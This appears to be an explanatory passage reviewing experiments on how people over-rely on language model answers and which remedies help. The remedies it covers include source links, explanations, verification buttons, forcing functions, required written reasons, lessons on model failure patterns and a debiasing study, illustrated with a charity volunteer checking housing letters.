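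Trust ratings don't show whether people accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by asking 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Each person saw answers attributed to an invented model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT. When an answer included sources, they added three links from the search engine Perplexity.

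| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Links made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Explanations made them agree more often with both, as in the experiment where lay people judged photographs of skin.

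Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By these figures, people would be more accurate with links and an explanation than with links alone if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. Most current models would exceed that rate on most questions, so a developer who cares about average accuracy has a reason to keep the explanations, even though they make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

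People opened at least one link about 26% of the time when they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. So even people who opened a link usually answered incorrectly, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some may have read too little of the page, or opened one that didn't settle the question.

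In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the participants opened sources about 64% of the time. Being observed probably made them more careful, though the set-up also differed in other ways. A charity that wants its volunteers to open sources may have to make this part of the job.

These results also depend on the links being good. Deloitte's report had many footnotes, and the doctors accepted more wrong answers when a model supplied a citation, which shows that a source can reassure people who should be checking.

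### Contradictions and a button for checking

People can sometimes catch an error without knowing anything about the subject. Kim and colleagues used twelve explanations for wrong answers, three of which contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

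The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that contradictions offer limited protection, since most people accepted an answer they could have found to be wrong with simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help the volunteer if her letter gave two different deadlines, but not if it gave the same wrong deadline twice.

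Another approach is to have someone else check the output. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. They chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the assistant's claims more credible when it was more conversational.

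Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and others had to press it before continuing. The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those given the choice pressed it. That share was much higher than the share who opened links in the other experiments, perhaps because each person had only one answer to check and thought they were testing the product.

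A person needs no medical knowledge to understand a verdict that the evidence doesn't support a claim, but someone has to supply a correct verdict. All the answers in this experiment were false, so it doesn't show whether the button would also have reduced people's trust in true answers. A letter about a particular tenant would also be harder to check than a general claim about ginger.

### Making people think first

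Cognitive forcing functions are rules or interface features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, first tested such functions with AI advice, using a simulated AI instead of a language model. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour.

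The AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which made them answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for workers using the forcing designs and 49% for workers without AI. The forcing designs cut the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

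But across all meals, the forcing groups were right 57% of the time and the others 56%, which is no significant difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, a rough calculation from these averages shows what happened on the rest:

without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

with forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing therefore seems to have lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. This threshold is approximate because the published averages are rounded, but forcing could easily do harm with a good AI, even though it suited a mediocre one in 2021.

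Workers found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could pick one that encourages over-reliance. Forcing gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong on the full task, it raised their share of correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

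These workers already knew something about food, since they found the right ingredient about half the time without help. The housing volunteer would have much less relevant knowledge. If she had to write down a deadline before opening the draft, she might anchor on her own bad guess. Or she might leave the space blank and realise she needs to ask someone, if the form allows a blank and a colleague is available.

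### Asking for a reason in writing

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a form of forcing that is closer to editing a draft. Students on a university data science course wrote short research proposals, and the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to suggest four sound changes and four flawed ones to each proposal. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or put the main hypothesis too late in the proposal.

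The main comparison involved 129 students. All accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | No reason required | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Requiring students to give reasons reduced acceptance of all four kinds of flawed suggestion and didn't significantly change acceptance of sound ones. Making eight separate decisions seems to have had little effect by itself. In another group, students could accept everything with one choice, and 32% did. All the students saw an on-screen note saying that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

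Many of the students' reasons were weak. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some repeated assurances in the model's output that the text would flow better. Only 14 of the students who rejected the fabricated theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it.

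Those students were right to reject the suggestion, but their reasoning wouldn't stop a housing volunteer from accepting an invented regulation that supported the tenant's case.

Students who didn't simply accept everything took a median of 297 seconds to decide with the requirement and 121 seconds without it, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The requirement prevented 24 acceptances for every 100 flawed suggestions. With half the suggestions flawed, students spent about three extra minutes for each flawed change the requirement prevented. If only one suggestion in twenty were flawed and students responded in the same way, they would spend about half an hour. That much time may be justified for a letter that could lose someone a deposit, but hardly for an invitation to the charity's summer party.

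The experiment can't show why the requirement worked. It may have worked because writing a reason takes time, or because students took the request for one as a sign that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues point out that students didn't become more suspicious of the sound suggestions, which counts against the second explanation. They also worry that the requirement mainly helps people who already know the subject. They couldn't test this because students took part anonymously and the study had no measure of their prior knowledge.

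### Teaching people where models fail

If people knew which questions a model tends to get wrong, they could focus their checking on those. Blanchard and colleagues found this kind of targeted information more promising than general warnings, citing an experiment in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. But an earlier attempt to teach people GPT-3.5's weaknesses hadn't improved their accuracy when they used it to answer multiple-choice questions, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

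They first asked whether the models' errors formed patterns worth teaching. For each type of question, they calculated two figures:

coverage = errors on this type of question / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this type / right answers on this type

A useful lesson needs high coverage and a high error ratio. High coverage means that the pattern accounts for many of the errors. A high error ratio means that people who avoid the model on questions that fit the pattern won't give up too many right answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, where the model gets one in three of these questions wrong.

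On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such types, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a lesson on it would leave people unprepared for most of GPT-4o's errors. A lower threshold would add more types, but people would then have to remember more rules and would distrust more correct answers. If stronger models' errors are generally more scattered, this kind of teaching will become harder as models improve.

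The next step is to find the patterns automatically, since nobody can sort a new model's mistakes by hand every few months. Stringham and colleagues tried four methods with mixed results. In the simplest, they gave another model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions often came close to the known patterns. The method from the earlier study did worse, so that study's participants may have learned from poor descriptions.

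The measure of success also mattered. People who learn that a model is weak at elementary mathematics may still use its answers because they can't do the sums themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. Accuracy rose most on general facts, from 13% to 87%, but fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, probably because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit.

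The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but many misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and there was no group without a lesson, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution for people who realise they shouldn't rely on the model but can't do the task themselves, which is the position of many lay users.

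In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a simpler lesson, which tells people when not to ask. The participants were Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw the material as images, and a control group saw neither. The 592 people in the analysis rated their likelihood of asking ChatGPT in higher-risk situations at 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The lesson didn't change their intentions for lower-risk situations.

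The lesson made people more cautious without putting them off ChatGPT altogether, and they needed no medical training to benefit. But Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and people may act differently when they are worried. The lesson also works only if people recognise that their situation is risky. The British participants who consulted chatbots about written medical scenarios tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, so a person with a dangerous headache might well treat it as a low-risk question.

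### A model that removes an anchor

All these remedies treat the model as the source of the error, but a model might also correct people's own biases. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a test by the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural research to public policy, with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group answered without AI, a second could consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to consult it, but their version asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

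To test anchoring, BIT asked participants whether more or fewer than 100 babies, or more or fewer than 50,000, are born in the United States each day. It told them the number was random, and they then gave their own estimates.

| | Gap between median estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| No model | about 24,000 | 0.48 |
| Optional model | about 9,600 | 0.19 |
| Required model | about 2,000 | 0.04 |
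| Model that only asked questions | about 19,600 | 0.39 |

The required model almost eliminated the effect of the random number, and median estimates after both anchors were close to the true figure of about 9,900. Participants had apparently replaced a random anchor with a good one. The model that only asked questions made no significant difference, which suggests that people improved because the ordinary model gave them the answer. Readily accepting a model's answer is sensible when the answer is right, but in the film experiment it led people to copy mistakes.

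The required model also reduced two other biases. One was sunk cost, the tendency to stick with a choice because of money already spent. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Having paid a large fee instead of a small deposit raised the share who kept the hotel by 29 percentage points without the model and 16 with it. The other was outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. A single bad journey raised the share who abandoned the better route to an airport by 32 points without the model and 10 with it.

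With magazine subscriptions, the model made people more susceptible to a decoy. BIT sometimes added a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together. This lowered the share who chose the cheap online subscription by about 10 percentage points without the model and 30 with it. In BIT's own trials, the model could explain that the decoy was there to make the expensive option look good and then recommend that option as the logical choice.

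When they later answered two similar questions without the model, people who had used it did no better than the others, so they don't seem to have learned to avoid the biases. Dropout makes all these results less certain. Of those who started, 94% of the group without a model finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use one. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink greatly or reverse if the people who left differed enough from those who stayed.

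### Which remedies work without subject knowledge

The experiments differ too much for an exact ranking, but they can be compared by what happened to right and wrong answers and what the user needed to know.

| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers | Does the user need to know the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Fell in one experiment | Generally fell too | Yes, to know what to doubt |
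| Links to good sources | Fell from 78% to 68% | Rose from 67% to 73% | Enough to understand the source |
| Button with a verdict | Untested, but trust fell among those who pressed it | Untested | No |
| Thinking first | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably fell | Yes |
| Written reasons | Fell from 65% to 41% | No significant change | Yes, for subtle errors |
| Lessons on failures | Untested, but people predicted failures better | Untested | Yes, to manage without the model |
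| Lessons on when not to ask | Untested | Untested | Enough to recognise a risk |

Links and written reasons did best at reducing acceptance of wrong output without reducing acceptance of correct output. But in both experiments, half of the answers or suggestions were wrong or flawed, and people who rarely see errors may stop opening links or start writing the same reason every time. Combining money with feedback also made people more selective in the puzzle experiments, but feedback requires someone who knows the right answer.

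Source links and required reasons worked better than the other remedies, but most people don't open links, and people who have to give a reason often write one without consulting anything. A charity could combine the two by asking the volunteer to copy out the sentence from an official source that supports each deadline and sum in the letter. If the letter cited an invented regulation, she would find no sentence to copy, and she wouldn't need to know the law to notice. She could still copy a real rule that doesn't apply to this tenant, and the exercise wouldn't alert her to a claim the letter had left out. None of these experiments tested the combination.
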